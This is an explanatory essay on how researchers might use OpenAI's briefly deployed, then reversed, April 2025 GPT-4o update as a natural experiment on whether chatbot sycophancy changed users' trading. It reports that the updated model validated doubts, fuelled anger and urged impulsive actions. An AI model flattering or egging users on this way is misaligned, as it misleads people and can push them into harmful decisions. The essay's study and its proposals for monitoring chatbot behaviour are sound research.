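Companies sometimes accidentally make a chatbot more agreeable for all its users at once. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI expected the change to be subtle and didn't announce it, and the update's timing had no obvious connection with the stock market. OpenAI reversed the update within days, so researchers could look for an effect that appeared and then disappeared.

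| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday, April 24 | Began releasing the update |
| Friday, April 25 | Completed the release |
| Late Sunday, April 27 | Changed the model's instructions to reduce the sycophancy |
| Monday, April 28 | Began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours |

Researchers could use account records to compare ChatGPT users with other investors before, during and after the update. Suppose the average trade grew from $1,000 to $1,080 among ChatGPT users during the update, and from $1,000 to $1,030 among other investors. The estimated effect would be $50, the difference between the two increases. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) used this method, called difference-in-differences, to study an AI writing tool by comparing countries that had received it with Australia. The method assumes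 that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the update. That is uncertain here because US tariff announcements had made markets turbulent that month, and ChatGPT users may have reacted to them differently from other investors.

The biggest problem is that Friday was the only full US trading day between the start of the release and the first fix, and some users may not have had the new version until late that day. Cryptocurrencies trade at weekends, so their records would cover two more days. The effect would be almost impossible to see in market-wide data. If 5% of trades followed a ChatGPT conversation and the update made those trades 10% larger, total volume would rise by only 0.5%.

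A study could also compare free and paying users at the end of the episode. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that free users got the earlier version back overnight and paying users got it later on April 29, so for some hours only paying users still had the update. But OpenAI had already changed the model's instructions, so the two versions may have differed much less than they had on Friday.

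Users may also have noticed the change and corrected for it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes people who compared versions of ChatGPT, tested the chatbot by posing as someone else and advised others to check its answers elsewhere. People may also ask different questions after an update. In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026), users who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 began trying new ways to phrase their requests. Before-and-after comparisons of those users are harder to trust because they chose when to switch. The GPT-4o update avoided that problem because OpenAI chose the date.

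The update also changed how the model used memory and recent information, not only how much it agreed with users. And a chatbot that urges people to act could increase trading without making anyone more confident. If trades grew on Friday and shrank again after the rollback, the update probably caused it, though not necessarily by making the model more agreeable. If they didn't grow, that would be only weak evidence against the hypothesis, because the period was so short.

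Future chatbot updates could provide better evidence if researchers recorded the chatbots' behavior daily. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) did this with several chatbots. When the French company Mistral switched its chatbot to a new version in September 2026, the average score it gave presidential actions fell from 3.20 to 2.50 in a single step. Users saw little more than a renamed option. Testing a chatbot's agreement with the same mistaken plans every day would show when it became more sycophantic and by how much.

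OpenAI could have run a much stronger study. Before the release, it gave the update to a small number of users in an A/B test, in which a company randomly assigns people to different versions of a product. It looked at their ratings, preferences and usage, and the results seemed good. With users' consent, a company could also ask people in such a test how confident they are in a plan before and after a conversation, then contact them a month later to find out what they did and how it turned out.
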